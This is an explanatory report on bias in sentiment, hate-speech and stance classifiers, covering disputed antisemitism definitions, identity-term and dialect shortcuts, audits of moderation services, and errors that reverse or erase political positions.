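To find the source, Plisiecki and colleagues removed the 459 training texts that mentioned the politicians, less than 6% of the total, and trained a second model. The table shows the share of variance in the scores that party and gender explained. The p-value is the share of random reshufflings that fitted at least as well as the original data.

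| What the model scored | Original model | After removing the texts |
|---|---|---|
| Names alone | 66.5% (p = 0.008) | 42.1% (p = 0.076) |
| Neutral sentences | 52.0% (p = 0.049) | 22.4% (p = 0.101) |
| Political sentences | 66.2% (p = 0.018) | 10.4% (p = 0.202) |

These percentages are inflated because the regression has five adjustable effects and only 22 observations. It would explain about 24% of the variance in random numbers. By that standard, no measurable effect remains in either kind of sentence after the removal. Corrected for this inflation, the figure for names in the original model is 54.7%. Gender also contributes a lot to the result, although the sample had only two women. Party alone explained 48.5% of the variance for names, with a p-value of 0.051.

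The removal is good evidence that most of the party gap came from those 459 texts and their labels, but it doesn't show that the annotators' politics caused the gap. Posts about a government may be angrier than posts about the opposition, and a fair annotator would then give them lower ratings. Plisiecki and colleagues tried to rule this out by adding each politician's average rating in the training texts to the regression, and the party gap barely changed. But that average mixes the tone of the posts with any bias of the annotators, so it can't separate the two. A better test would have been to swap the politicians' names at random before the students rated the posts, as Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer did with parties.

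The students' reported politics don't fit the scores neatly either. In the paper's preprint, Plisiecki, Lenartowicz and colleagues (2024) describe a two-question survey that they sent to the student annotators five months later. Fifteen of the 20 replied. All of them agreed that gay people should be free to live as they choose, but they split evenly on reducing income differences, with five agreeing, five disagreeing and five neutral. The names of politicians from Confederation, a party on the right to far right, scored about three points higher than those from the New Left. If the students' progressive social views had shaped the labels, the New Left names should have scored well above Confederation's. The researchers suggest in the preprint that the students may have disliked the government more than they favoured any ideology. In the published version, they move the survey to an appendix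 and call it tentative.

The preprint recommended word lists as an "ideologically neutral alternative". A word list gives each emotional word a fixed value, and a program averages the values of the words in a text. Anyone can inspect the list for slanted entries, which is much harder to do with a transformer's weights. The published paper, however, warns that lists can have biases of their own and mainly recommends them as a check on a model's results.

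That is the better advice, because word lists are much less accurate. *Reducing social biases in text-based emotion prediction* (Plisiecki, 2026), a follow-up on the same Polish data, reports a correlation with the human ratings of 0.57 for a word list and 0.88 for RoBERTa. A simple list also misses negation, so "not happy" counts as happy. The comparison somewhat favours RoBERTa, because a model that copies the annotators' shared prejudices scores higher, but this is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

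Plisiecki also built a model that receives the emotional value of each word and the grammar of the sentence, but not the words themselves. Its correlation was 0.72, and party had no significant effect on its scores. For names alone, the estimates were so imprecise that the test could have missed a gap as large as the original one. The result for neutral sentences is more convincing, because the gap between the ruling coalition and Civic Coalition, the main centrist opposition, fell from 3.7 points to 0.2.

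### When the definition itself is in dispute

Detailed rules can limit the influence of annotators' own opinions, but someone has to choose the rules. For example, two widely known definitions of antisemitism differ on whether some criticism of Israel is antisemitic.

The International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance (IHRA), an intergovernmental body, defines antisemitism in its *Working definition of antisemitism* (2016) as "a certain perception of Jews, which may be expressed as hatred toward Jews", and adds 11 examples. They include holding Israel to a double standard, comparing its policies to those of the Nazis, and denying Jews the right to self-determination, for instance by calling the existence of a State of Israel racist. The text also says that context matters and that criticism of Israel similar to criticism of any other country is not antisemitic.

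IHRA counts 43 countries that have adopted or endorsed its definition of antisemitism. It argues that a shared definition helps organisations track antisemitism across borders and moderate content, including by training AI tools. The American Jewish Committee, which took part in the original drafting, argues in *The Working Definition of Antisemitism* that governments show they understand the threat when they adopt the definition. Critics say the definition is vague and can obstruct campaigns for Palestinian rights. According to the encyclopedia article *IHRA definition of antisemitism*, they include Kenneth Stern, who contributed to the original draft and opposes its use on university campuses in ways that might undermine free speech.

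A group of scholars wrote *The Jerusalem Declaration on Antisemitism* (2021) as an alternative, and more than 400 have signed it. It defines antisemitism as "discrimination, prejudice, hostility or violence against Jews as Jews". Of its 15 guidelines, five give examples concerning Israel that are antisemitic on the face of it, and five give examples that are not. The second five include opposing Zionism, supporting boycotts, and evidence-based criticism of Israel's founding principles.

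The drafters wanted the Jerusalem Declaration on Antisemitism to distinguish harsh political debate from antisemitic speech, they say in The Forward's *A new declaration aims to fight antisemitism without curtailing free speech*. The Algemeiner's *Why the Flawed ‘Jerusalem Declaration on Antisemitism’ Risks Setting Back Efforts* (2021) objects that the declaration drops the warning about Nazi comparisons and excuses, in a convoluted way, calls for the elimination of Israel.

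An annotator who had only the text would probably label these sentences as follows:

| Sentence | IHRA | Jerusalem Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| "Jews secretly control the banks." | Antisemitic | Antisemitic |
| "Jews everywhere are to blame for what Israel does." | Antisemitic | Antisemitic |
| "Israel has been a racist project from the start." | Antisemitic | Not antisemitic |
| "Israel is doing to Gaza what the Nazis did." | Antisemitic | Unclear |
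| "One state with equal rights for all should replace Israel." | Unclear | Not antisemitic |
| "Israel should stop building settlements." | Not antisemitic | Not antisemitic |

The Nazi comparison is unclear under the Jerusalem Declaration because it allows comparisons with "other historical cases" but names only settler-colonialism and apartheid.

The definition of antisemitism determines what counts as a classifier's error. If 1,000 posts about Israel include 100 that are antisemitic under both definitions, 100 under IHRA's only and 800 under neither, a classifier that flags the first two groups makes no errors under IHRA's definition but has 100 false positives under the other. A classifier that flags only the first group misses 100 posts under IHRA's definition and makes no errors under the other.

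| | Errors by IHRA labels | Errors by Jerusalem Declaration labels |
|---|---|---|
| Flags 200 posts | None | 100 false positives (rate 11%) |
| Flags 100 posts | 100 false negatives (rate 50%) | None |

Each classifier is perfect by one standard and biased by the other. People who think the first silences critics of Israel could agree on every number with people who think the second ignores antisemitism, and still disagree with them about which classifier to fix.

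Researchers often choose IHRA's definition. In *Antisemitic Messages?* (2023), annotators labeling tweets had to apply it even when they disagreed with it. If they found a tweet antisemitic but no part of the definition covered it, they had to label it "not antisemitic" and tick a box to record their disagreement. This makes the labels more consistent. The definition was sometimes narrower than the annotators' own judgment. For example, it did not cover most of the new distortions of the Holocaust that they saw after the Covid pandemic began.

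Patel, Mehta and Blackburn (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Antisemitism*, tested eight language models on 11,315 tweets from this dataset. They acknowledge the free speech objections to IHRA's definition, but their accuracy scores necessarily measure agreement with it. When they asked the models to define antisemitism, five of the eight referred to IHRA, so a prompt that leaves the term undefined may still favour one side of the dispute.

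Convenience also affects which definition researchers choose. *The Surge of Anti-Semitism in German Social Media* (Wiedemann and Wehrend, 2026) used IHRA's definition partly because the Jerusalem Declaration relies on context and the speaker's intent, which a post usually doesn't reveal. Even so, its two coders disagreed on about 14% of 400 posts, and the study used the labels of the one who specialised in antisemitism. It found a sharp rise in antisemitic posts on Facebook and Telegram after the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023. On Facebook, posts alleging genocide in Gaza were the most likely to contain antisemitic views. Classic conspiracy theories, which dominated on Telegram, count as antisemitic under either definition, but the figures for Israel-related antisemitism could change considerably under the Jerusalem Declaration.

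## False positives caused by identity terms, dialect, slurs and quotation

Even when annotators agree on every label, a classifier can learn to predict the labels from features that often accompany them in the training data but don't justify them. This is called shortcut learning. In hate speech detection, the usual shortcuts are the names of groups, features of a dialect, slurs, and phrases that hateful users repeat. The classifier then flags acceptable posts that contain these features.

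### How a name becomes evidence of hate

Jigsaw's own researchers worked out why an early version of Perspective scored "I am a gay man" as toxic. Its training data consisted of 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. According to Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, the word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. In their test set, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If the same was true of the training data, the counts were roughly these:

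| | Toxic | Not toxic | Odds of being toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments with "gay" | 370 | 270 | 1.4 to 1 |
| All other comments | 11,900 | 115,280 | 0.1 to 1 |

About 58% of the comments with the word are toxic, and their odds of being toxic are about 13 times those of other comments. The annotators may have labelled them all correctly.

Training on this imbalance raises the model's toxicity scores for comments containing "gay". Each comment pushes the raw number for "toxic" up or down in proportion to y − p, where y is 1 for a toxic comment and 0 for any other, and p is the model's current probability that the comment is toxic. If the model starts by giving every comment a probability of 0.096, each toxic comment with "gay" pushes up by 0.904 and each harmless one pushes down by 0.096. The total is 370 × 0.904 − 270 × 0.096, or about 309 upwards, so the weights that respond to "gay"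 rise. If this word were the model's only input, the pushes would cancel out only at p = 0.58.

Real comments contain clues other than identity terms. Once the model has learned to associate "hate" with toxicity, it already gives "I hate gay people" a high probability of being toxic, so training on that comment adds little to the weight of "gay". The word keeps its weight when the model can't use the other clues, or when there are too few harmless comments containing it to reduce that weight. Dixon and colleagues blame the lack of harmless examples. Their model could use context, but training rarely penalised it for ignoring context. Even if it had flagged all 270 harmless comments containing "gay", its accuracy on the training data would have dropped by only 0.2 percentage points.

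The imbalance varied by group. "Queer" was five times as common in toxic comments as in all comments, "homosexual" four times and "Muslim" twice. "Feminist", the listed term closest to a political position, was equally common in both.

Dixon and colleagues measured the effect by putting about 50 identity terms into sentence templates such as "I hate all ___", producing 77,000 test sentences. They then added up the gaps between each term's false positive rate and the overall rate. The sum, 74.1, is too high for one model with 50 terms, so it presumably covers all ten copies they trained. If so, the average gap was about 15 percentage points. Adding 4,620 harmless passages containing the terms to the training data cut the average gap to about 10 points, while adding the same number of random passages did not help.

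In another example, from slides published by Data Council, the sentence "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today" scored 0.82 for toxicity, just over the default threshold of 0.8 in the comment software Talk.

### Dialect as a shortcut

A classifier can also produce false positives when a text names no group. For *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Sap, Card and colleagues trained classifiers on two widely used collections of tweets. They used a word-based program to estimate whether each tweet was in African American English or "white-aligned" English, the kind typical of white users.

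| Wrongly given the label | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|
| "Offensive" (first dataset) | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| "Abusive" (second dataset) | 26.0% | 4.5% |

In the first dataset, overall accuracy was higher for African American English, at 94.3% against 87.5%, even though the classifier misclassified 46.3% of the non-offensive tweets in the dialect. Since it misclassified only 5.7% of all tweets in the dialect, at most about 12% of those tweets can have been non-offensive. The dataset's creators collected tweets by searching for terms from a database of hate speech, so the dataset contained very little ordinary conversation in the dialect.

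The same pattern appeared in a separate collection of 56 million tweets. The first classifier gave tweets in African American English an average probability of 38.7% of being offensive, compared with 18.5% for tweets in white-aligned English. The gap was smaller, 20.0% against 13.5%, between users who had reported their own race as African American or white. This may be partly because the program identifies the dialect in part by words such as "ass" and a reclaimed form of the n-word, so the first comparison mixes the effect of dialect with that of swearing.

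Problems with the labels caused some of the false positives. Annotators were less likely to say that a tweet could offend someone when Sap and colleagues told them which dialect it was probably in. The average rating fell from 0.55 to 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, found racial bias in classifiers trained on each of five Twitter datasets. This early work on identity terms and dialect does not settle how transformers behave. Dixon's team used a convolutional network and Sap's team used a recurrent one, both older designs.

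Later results suggest that switching to transformers did not remove the problem. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) tested toxic-bert, a widely used BERT-based classifier. On average, it scored text in African American English 1.8 times as high for toxicity as text in standard American English, and 8.8 times as high for "identity hate". A large ratio can come from two very small scores, so the 8.8 ratio doesn't mean the model would flag 8.8 times as many posts. Ghimire points out that the number flagged depends on the chosen threshold.

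### An audit of five commercial services

In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) tested whether companies that sell moderation tools had corrected these faults. Between March and August 2024, they sent five million queries to services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and to Perspective. They used four datasets: long online comments (Civil Comments), short social media posts (HateXplain), posts with implied stereotypes (SBIC), and mostly machine-written texts that express hate without slurs (ToxiGen).

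Each cell gives the false positive rate first and the false negative rate second, in per cent:

| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5 / 8.1 | 44.2 / 20.0 | 12.9 / 25.1 | 7.2 / 51.9 |
| Google | 58.4 / 1.8 | 76.8 / 4.0 | 50.3 / 22.4 | 39.1 / 35.5 |
| Microsoft | 20.4 / 28.1 | 61.2 / 10.3 | 32.0 / 42.0 | 16.4 / 63.9 |
| OpenAI | 17.1 / 25.6 | 41.1 / 8.9 | 9.0 / 53.4 | 5.6 / 33.2 |
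| Perspective | 3.3 / 20.9 | 42.3 / 20.6 | 21.8 / 55.0 | 1.2 / 75.4 |

OpenAI's reported miss rate of 33.2% on ToxiGen is doubtful. Its accuracy was 70.3% and half the texts were hateful, which implies that it missed about 54% of the hateful ones.

On HateXplain, every service wrongly flagged more than 40% of the acceptable posts. On the two datasets of implicit hate, most services missed a large share of the hateful texts. A classifier that relies on slurs and group names would make both kinds of error. The thresholds also contributed. Perspective missed three quarters of the hateful texts in ToxiGen, but its AUC there was 82.9%, so a lower threshold would have caught many more.

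Some groups fared much worse than others. On 400 ToxiGen texts about Jewish people, half of them harmless, Google's service called 385 toxic.

To isolate the effect of the names, Hartmann and colleagues took sentences that mention a minority and replaced its name with that of the matching majority group, such as "gay" with "straight". "Gay" raised the score by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. For several other groups the effect was small, and names for Latin American people often scored slightly lower than "white". Google had high false positive rates on texts about Muslims, but the name itself did not strongly affect its scores, so something else in those texts must have caused the false positives.

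The researchers also hid words in different combinations to estimate how much each one contributed to a wrong decision. The words that most often led to false positives included "gay", "jews" and "muslim". They also included "traitor" for OpenAI, "coward" for Amazon and Perspective, and "tax" and "christians" for Google, all of which are common in political arguments. Words such as "lucky", "health" and "brave" made the services miss hateful texts.

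Finally, two of the researchers read 928 false positives and 1,086 misses and sorted them by type. Depending on the service, these were some of the shares:

| Type of text | Share of the errors they read |
|---|---|
| Neutral sentence with a group's name | 6–27% of false positives |
| Descriptive statement | 9–35% of false positives |
| Counterspeech | 6–9% of false positives |
| Reclaimed slur | 0–10% of false positives |
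| Implicit hate | 19–28% of misses |

These percentages are shares of each service's errors, not error rates. If 9% of a service's false positives are counterspeech, the service could have flagged nearly all the counterspeech in the data or very little of it, depending on how much there was. The readers also disagreed with some of the reference labels, judging 2–13% of the supposed false positives to be hateful and 7–12% of the supposed misses to be harmless.

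### Slurs that the group has reclaimed

Members of a group sometimes use a slur for themselves without hostility, so the word doesn't reliably show what a post means, and often the rest of the post doesn't either. For *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) asked Black people, LGBTQIA+ people and women to judge 100 posts for each of three slurs: the n-word, the f-word against gay men and the b-word. Even within a community, annotators hardly agreed. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement, they scored 0.06 for the n-word, 0.15 for the f-word and 0.21 for the b-word. Each slur had only six to nine annotators, mostly recruited through networks of AI researchers.

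The majority's answer is therefore a shaky reference label, but Chance and Chang (2026) had to use it in *Policy Over Purpose* to test eight language models and moderation systems on the same 300 posts, with Perspective for comparison. Agreement with the majority ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, where 0 is again chance, and was worst for the n-word. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so always answering "reclaimed" would be right about 59% of the time. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation model did better, and only with definitions in the prompt.

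WildGuard, a moderation model from the Allen Institute for AI, flagged every reclaimed use of a slur. Its developers built it mainly to screen conversations with chatbots, so it is unfair to judge its quality on short social media posts, but the result is still fair evidence of what would happen if a platform used it.

Defining reclaimed and derogatory use in the prompt helped some models, including GPT-4o and Google's Gemma 2, but made Llama 3 worse. For ShieldGemma, another Google model, Chance and Chang added a rule allowing reclaimed language. The model's average violation score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones, so the rule would let more real attacks through. Current models may read the posts better than these small or older ones, but no model can tell who wrote a post if the text doesn't reveal it.

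### Quoting a claim in order to refute it

Counterspeech causes a related problem. "The election was stolen" and "There is no evidence for the claim that the election was stolen" share a phrase but have opposite meanings. Philosophers would say that the first sentence uses the phrase and the second mentions it. If the phrase appears mostly in false posts in the training data, a classifier comes to rely on it as a shortcut, just as it does with a group's name. The words that reverse the meaning, such as "claim" and "no", appear in all sorts of posts, so they are weak evidence on their own.

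In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) measured the effect with pairs of harmful statements and replies that refute them. Experts wrote the replies to hate speech, while social media users and paid participants wrote the replies to misinformation, which were mostly about Covid vaccines. The longest run of words that a reply shared with the original statement averaged 3.4 words.

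| Classifier | Refutations wrongly flagged | Harmful statements missed |
|---|---|---|
| *Hate speech* | | |
| Perspective (toxicity) | 20.0% | 36.7% |
| RoBERTa | 17.8% | 26.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 11.1% | 22.2% |
| GPT-4 | 8.9% | 20.0% |
| *Misinformation* | | |
| RoBERTa (fake news) | 97.9% | 5.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 22.1% | 13.9% |
| GPT-4 | 10.2% | 8.0% |

The RoBERTa model flagged 95% of the false claims and 98% of the refutations, so the 97.9% figure is weak evidence about the effect of quotation. The model may have treated any short post about vaccines as fake news.

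GPT-4 often made mistakes when the researchers separately asked it whether a reply used the harmful words or only mentioned them. It wrongly flagged 15.8% of the replies it had misread in this way, compared with 4.5% of the others. It also wrongly flagged 12.2% of replies to hate against Jewish people but only 1.2% of replies to hate against women, so the names of groups still affected its errors.

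GPT-4 wrongly flagged 25.0% of the misinformation refutations that contained quotation marks and 9.8% of those that didn't, although the first figure seems to rest on only 20 texts. Quotation marks should have made it obvious that a text was mentioning a claim rather than making it. Refutations with blunt phrases like "fake news" and "lies" were less likely to be flagged as misinformation, while those with words such as "please", "correct" and "CDC" were more likely to be.

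As a remedy, Gligorić and colleagues changed the prompt. They explained the difference between use and mention, told the model that mentioning harmful language doesn't make a text harmful, gave examples, and asked it to reason step by step before answering.

| GPT-4 | Original prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech: refutations flagged | 8.9% | 1.6% |
| Hate speech: harmful statements caught | 80.0% | 77.6% |
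| Misinformation: refutations flagged | 10.2% | 4.2% |
| Misinformation: harmful statements caught | 92.0% | 89.6% |

For every 1,000 hateful posts and 1,000 refutations, the new prompt would wrongly flag about 73 fewer refutations but miss about 24 more hateful posts. The hate speech result seems to be based on a drop from 23 errors to 4, so the exact size of the improvement is uncertain. Exempting mentions also lets people repeat hateful language while pretending to object to it, a risk the researchers acknowledge.

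GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 are long out of date, and current models probably make fewer of these mistakes. *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?* (2026) tested much simpler classifiers on 144 sentences in a mix of Hindi and English. Half used a misogynistic slur and half condemned it. The researchers masked the slur so that only the surrounding words could separate the two groups. The best classifier wrongly flagged none of the 72 condemnations but missed 14 of the 72 real uses. Even a simple model can therefore learn the cues for condemnation from suitable examples.

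### When the heat is real

Quotations and slurs don't explain every high toxicity score. *Assessing How Hate, Counterspeech, and Toxicity Affect Hate Group Newcomers* (Hickey, Fessler and colleagues, 2026) studied replies to newcomers in 104 hate forums on Reddit. On average, Perspective scored counterspeech 88% higher for toxicity than other replies in the same forums that weren't hate speech. The researchers suspected that quotes and slurs were raising the scores, but the averages barely changed when they deleted quoted text, replaced common slurs with neutral terms, and scored the replies again.

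This limits how far the results from *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention* apply, but the two studies don't contradict each other. Gligorić and colleagues used replies written to persuade, many of them by experts, while the Reddit users were replying to people who had just posted hate speech, and many of these replies were probably rude. Deleting quotes also leaves paraphrases in place. Hickey and colleagues compared average scores, not errors, and about a fifth of the replies that their model identified as counterspeech probably weren't counterspeech.

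A high toxicity score for a furious reply is correct if the label is toxicity, because a rude reply counts as toxic whichever side it takes. If the platform uses the score to detect hate speech, the same result is a false positive unless the reply is also hateful.

### Why dissenters meet these errors often

People who oppose a dominant view have reasons to write in ways that trigger these shortcuts. They quote the claims they reject, because readers already know those claims and may not know the reply. They name the groups whose treatment they are protesting. They are often angry, and call a minister a traitor or a coward.

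Errors on posts that quote an opponent can give two political groups different false positive rates, even when the classifier treats both groups' quoting posts identically. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 10% of acceptable posts that quote an opponent and 2% of all other acceptable posts, whoever writes them. If supporters of a government quote opponents in 10% of their acceptable posts, their false positive rate is 2.8%. If dissenters do so in half of theirs, their rate is 6%, more than twice as high.

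The same applies to dissenters whatever their politics. Someone who argues against a popular immigration policy will also name groups and quote the other side. None of the studies in this section sorted acceptable posts by the writer's political position, so the size of this gap in practice is unknown.

Classifiers can also learn to treat political names as evidence of abuse. *Navigating Dialectal Bias and Ethical Complexities in Levantine Arabic Hate Speech Detection* (Haj Ahmed, Yew and colleagues, 2024) examines the only public hate speech dataset for the Arabic of Syria, Lebanon, Jordan and Palestine. The dataset's creators searched for keywords about Lebanese politics, and one politician, Gebran Bassil, appears in it more than 1,000 times. If most of those tweets are labelled abusive, a classifier trained on them could flag ordinary criticism of him. The paper does not measure false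 positive rates, but it describes a similar problem on Meta's platforms, where automated systems often removed posts containing "shaheed". The systems associated the word, which means "martyr", with terrorism, but people use it to honour the dead.

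## Errors that reverse or erase a political position

Researchers also use classifiers to measure opinion, for example to estimate how many posts support a law. Reversals and erasures can distort these estimates, even though no posts are removed as a result.

### Anger in favour of a cause

People can support a cause in angry words, as in "It makes me sick that nurses have to strike for a living wage", so a researcher who treats negative sentiment as opposition will count some supporters as opponents.

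Aldayel and Magdy (2019), in *Assessing Sentiment of the Expressed Stance on Social Media*, measured how often a tweet's sentiment differs from its stance. They used two sets of tweets that people had labelled for sentiment and stance: SemEval, a standard benchmark of about 4,000 tweets on topics such as abortion and climate change, and 6,324 replies that they collected. In both sets, more than half of the supportive tweets were negative in sentiment. Among the replies on LGBTQ issues, 30% were negative but only 7% took an opposing stance, so a count based on sentiment would have overstated the opposition more than fourfold.

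Stance also depends on the target. *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets* (2016) explains that a tweet in favour of legalising abortion is labelled "against" if the target is the pro-life movement. A more accurate sentiment classifier doesn't solve this problem, because it still measures sentiment rather than stance towards a target.

### Why common positions absorb rare ones

Even a classifier trained on stance tends to undercount rare positions. Bayes' theorem shows why:

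P(minority | text) / P(majority | text) = [P(text | minority) / P(text | majority)] × [P(minority) / P(majority)]

The left side is the posterior odds, which compare how probable the two stances are given the text. The first term on the right is the likelihood ratio, which compares how likely people with each stance are to write such a text. The last term is the prior odds, which compare how common the two stances are.

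Suppose 90% of posts support a law and 10% oppose it, and opponents are three times as likely as supporters to write a certain text. The posterior odds that the writer opposes the law are 3 × 10/90, or 1 to 3, which is a probability of 25%. A classifier that picks the more probable label therefore labels the text as supportive. It would label the text as opposed only if opponents were more than nine times as likely as supporters to write it.

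The classifier is right to do this if the aim is accuracy, since 75 of every 100 such texts do come from supporters. The cost appears in the totals. Here are 1,000 posts about the law:

| Wording of the post | Supporters | Opponents | Classifier's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A slogan against the law | 18 | 40 | Opposes |
| A sceptical question | 90 | 30 | Supports |
| Anything else | 792 | 30 | Supports |

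The classifier is 92.2% accurate, but when 100 posts are opposing, it labels only 58 posts as opposing, and 18 of those labels are wrong. It therefore misses 60% of the opponents. If the two sides were equally large and each wrote as it does now, most sceptical questions would come from opponents. The classifier would then label those questions as opposing and miss only 30% of the opponents.

A fine-tuned classifier learns how common each label is from its training examples, so it can misclassify a position that is popular in a country but rare in the training data. If the only labels are "for" and "against", it assigns the rarer position to the more common side, which reverses it. If "neither" is the most common label, it labels the rare position "neither", which erases it.

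In *Stance Detection in Prediction Markets*, Mbrice (2026) used three labels to classify 2,229 comments from Polymarket, a site where people bet on elections, sports and other events. Only 8.7% of the comments opposed the outcome in question, while 63.1% were neutral. A fine-tuned RoBERTa model found just 10% of the opposing comments in the test set. It found 45% when Mbrice put the market's question in front of each comment, yet overall accuracy was 65% both times. The 10% and 45% figures are rough because the test set had only about 29 opposing comments. Opposing an outcome here means betting that it won't happen, which isn't the same as political dissent.

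Mbrice had already tried to compensate for the imbalance with class weights, which make errors on rare classes count more in training. An error on an opposing comment counted about seven times as much as one on a neutral comment. Weights can also overcorrect. If they made the two sides count equally in the example of the law, the classifier would label the sceptical questions as opposing too. It would find 70 of the 100 opponents but report a total of 178.

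The rare class can also be "none" rather than a dissenting stance. The classifier in *TTLab at StanceEval-2026* (2026), an entry in a competition on Arabic stance detection, had trouble with this label, which made up only about 5% of the examples on women's empowerment. Class weights kept the classifier from losing the label, while adding more examples of it did more to separate the two opposing stances.

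A dataset can also omit a political position. Volf and Simko (2025), in *Political Leaning and Politicalness Classification of Texts*, collected 12 American datasets for classifying texts as left, centre or right. Five contain no centrist texts, so a classifier trained on one of these would have to label every moderate text as left or right. Most of the news datasets give each article the leaning of its outlet. In one of them, most of the articles that Volf and Simko checked after a filter rejected them were not about politics. A classifier trained on such data can learn to assign a political leaning to texts that have none.

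### Extra training that changes the direction of errors

Chatterjee and Bauer tested whether RoBERTa would make fewer reversals and erasures if it first learned more about political news. They trained four versions on the same 339,215 news articles. All four learned to predict hidden words and to group articles by political side. For the grouping, the training takes two articles from the same side, a and p, and one from the other side, n. The penalty is

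max(d(a, p) − d(a, n) + 1, 0)

where d is the distance between two articles' vectors. It falls to zero once n is at least one unit further from a than p is.

The baseline version had no additional training task. A second version also learned to predict each article's themes, a third its tone (how positive or negative it is), and a fourth both. The themes and tone scores came from GDELT, a database of world news. Chatterjee and Bauer then fine-tuned these four versions and ordinary RoBERTa to classify the ideology of tweets, bias in news sentences, and stance in the SemEval tweets.

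Ordinary RoBERTa labelled a tweet as against feminism, apparently because the writer was complaining, but the complaint was that people fail to understand feminism. It also labelled a sarcastic tweet with the hashtag "#feminismiscruelty" as in favour. All four versions retrained to fix such errors labelled both tweets correctly.

For ideology and stance, Chatterjee and Bauer measured how often each classifier reversed a clear position. For media bias, they measured erasure (the false negative rate for biased sentences) and "attribution" (the false positive rate). The table gives some of the results in per cent. "Biased wording" is the paper's "lexical bias", as opposed to a slanted choice of facts.

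| Error | Ordinary RoBERTa | Baseline | With themes | With tone | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *New York Times*: biased wording missed | 39.2 | 52.7 | 44.2 | 42.7 | 36.9 |
| *New York Times*: other sentences flagged | 12.9 | 11.6 | 12.0 | 12.8 | 15.9 |
| Fox News: biased wording missed | 57.2 | 51.6 | 51.6 | 51.2 | 45.4 |
| Stance "against" labelled "favour" | 17.5 | 12.8 | 8.2 | 16.2 | 15.2 |
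| Stance "favour" labelled "against" | 21.3 | 29.3 | 54.8 | 24.6 | 24.1 |

Chatterjee and Bauer emphasise a trade-off. Compared with the baseline, the version that learned both themes and tone reduced erasure at the *New York Times* from 52.7% to 36.9%, but increased reversals of "against" to "favour" from 12.8% to 15.2%. These results come from different tasks with separately fine-tuned classifiers, so a researcher could use one version for media bias and another for stance. Trade-offs within each task are harder to avoid, as the version that missed less bias at the *Times* also flagged more unbiased sentences there, an effect similar to lowering its threshold.

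The improvement also looks smaller next to ordinary RoBERTa, which missed 39.2%, because most of the 15.8-point drop only undid harm from the baseline training. The results also varied a lot, with standard deviations of 12.5 and 17.2 points for the *Times* figures across ten splits of the data. The 2.4-point rise in reversals is smaller than the standard deviation of 4.2 points across the three runs of the version with both signals. On the six main performance scores, the only difference from the baseline with a 95% confidence interval that excludes zero is a 3.5-point loss in detecting a slanted choice of facts.

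A classifier can improve on every outlet's text and still make a comparison between outlets less fair. Suppose Fox News and the *Times* each publish 100 sentences with biased wording. The baseline would find 48 at Fox and 47 at the *Times*. The version with both signals would find about 55 and 63, which would make the *Times* look more biased than Fox.

The most lopsided errors concerned Donald Trump, whose name was not among the targets in the stance training data. The baseline labelled 51.2% of pro-Trump tweets as against him, but only 2.8% of anti-Trump tweets as in favour of him. Both groups of tweets have the same target, so this difference is a bias by viewpoint. Ordinary RoBERTa had a lower overall reversal rate, 9.8% compared with 18.8%, but scored much worse at recognising either stance. It probably avoided reversals by labelling most of the tweets "none", which erases the positions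 they express.

### Three methods, two opposite pictures of Telegram

*A Social Media Analysis of Discourse on the Israel–Palestine Conflict on Telegram* (Zafeiropoulos, Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) compared three stance classifiers on 87,617 English messages from eight pro-Israel and eight pro-Palestinian channels. The first was a word list that gives each term one to three points for its side, such as three for "ethnic cleansing" on the Palestinian side and two for "hostages" on the Israeli side. The second was DeBERTa, a relative of BERT, which had no training on the task and assigned the label that best followed from the message. The third was BERTweet, a model pretrained on 850 million tweets, which the researchers fine-tuned on messages from the channels.

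One person labelled 736 messages to test the methods: 253 pro-Palestinian, 253 pro-Israel and 230 neutral. BERTweet was the most accurate, at 72.1%, followed by DeBERTa at 64.5% and the word list at 60.6%. In the table, "erased" means that a method classified the message as neutral. Some of BERTweet's figures are calculated from the totals in the paper.

| Method | Pro-Palestinian, reversed | Pro-Palestinian, erased | Pro-Israel, reversed | Pro-Israel, erased |
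|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 13 | 84 | 47 | 72 |
| DeBERTa | 24 | 118 | 6 | 69 |
| BERTweet | 16 | 47 | 28 | 40 |

The word list reversed 47 pro-Israel messages but only 13 pro-Palestinian ones. This is further evidence against the suggestion in Plisiecki and colleagues' preprint that word lists are an ideologically neutral alternative to trained models. Someone still has to choose the words. This list had 227 pro-Palestinian terms and 169 pro-Israel terms, and it counted "Gaza" as weakly pro-Palestinian. It labelled one message pro-Palestinian because the message mentioned Gaza and the humanitarian crisis, even though the message called the crisis manufactured and blamed Hamas and the United Nations for undelivered aid.

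DeBERTa leaned the other way, mainly by erasing pro-Palestinian messages. Some of these erasures are debatable. One message reported that Iranian air defences had shot down a drone. The annotator labelled it pro-Palestinian because the channel treats Iran as part of the same struggle. DeBERTa classified it as neutral, as many readers would if they saw only the text. Only one person labelled the messages, so it is unknown how often a second annotator would have agreed.

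On the full collection, the two methods give opposite pictures:

| Method | Pro-Palestinian | Pro-Israel | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 28.3% | 15.8% | 55.9% |
| DeBERTa | 14.5% | 27.4% | 58.1% |
| BERTweet | 27.9% | 30.6% | 41.5% |

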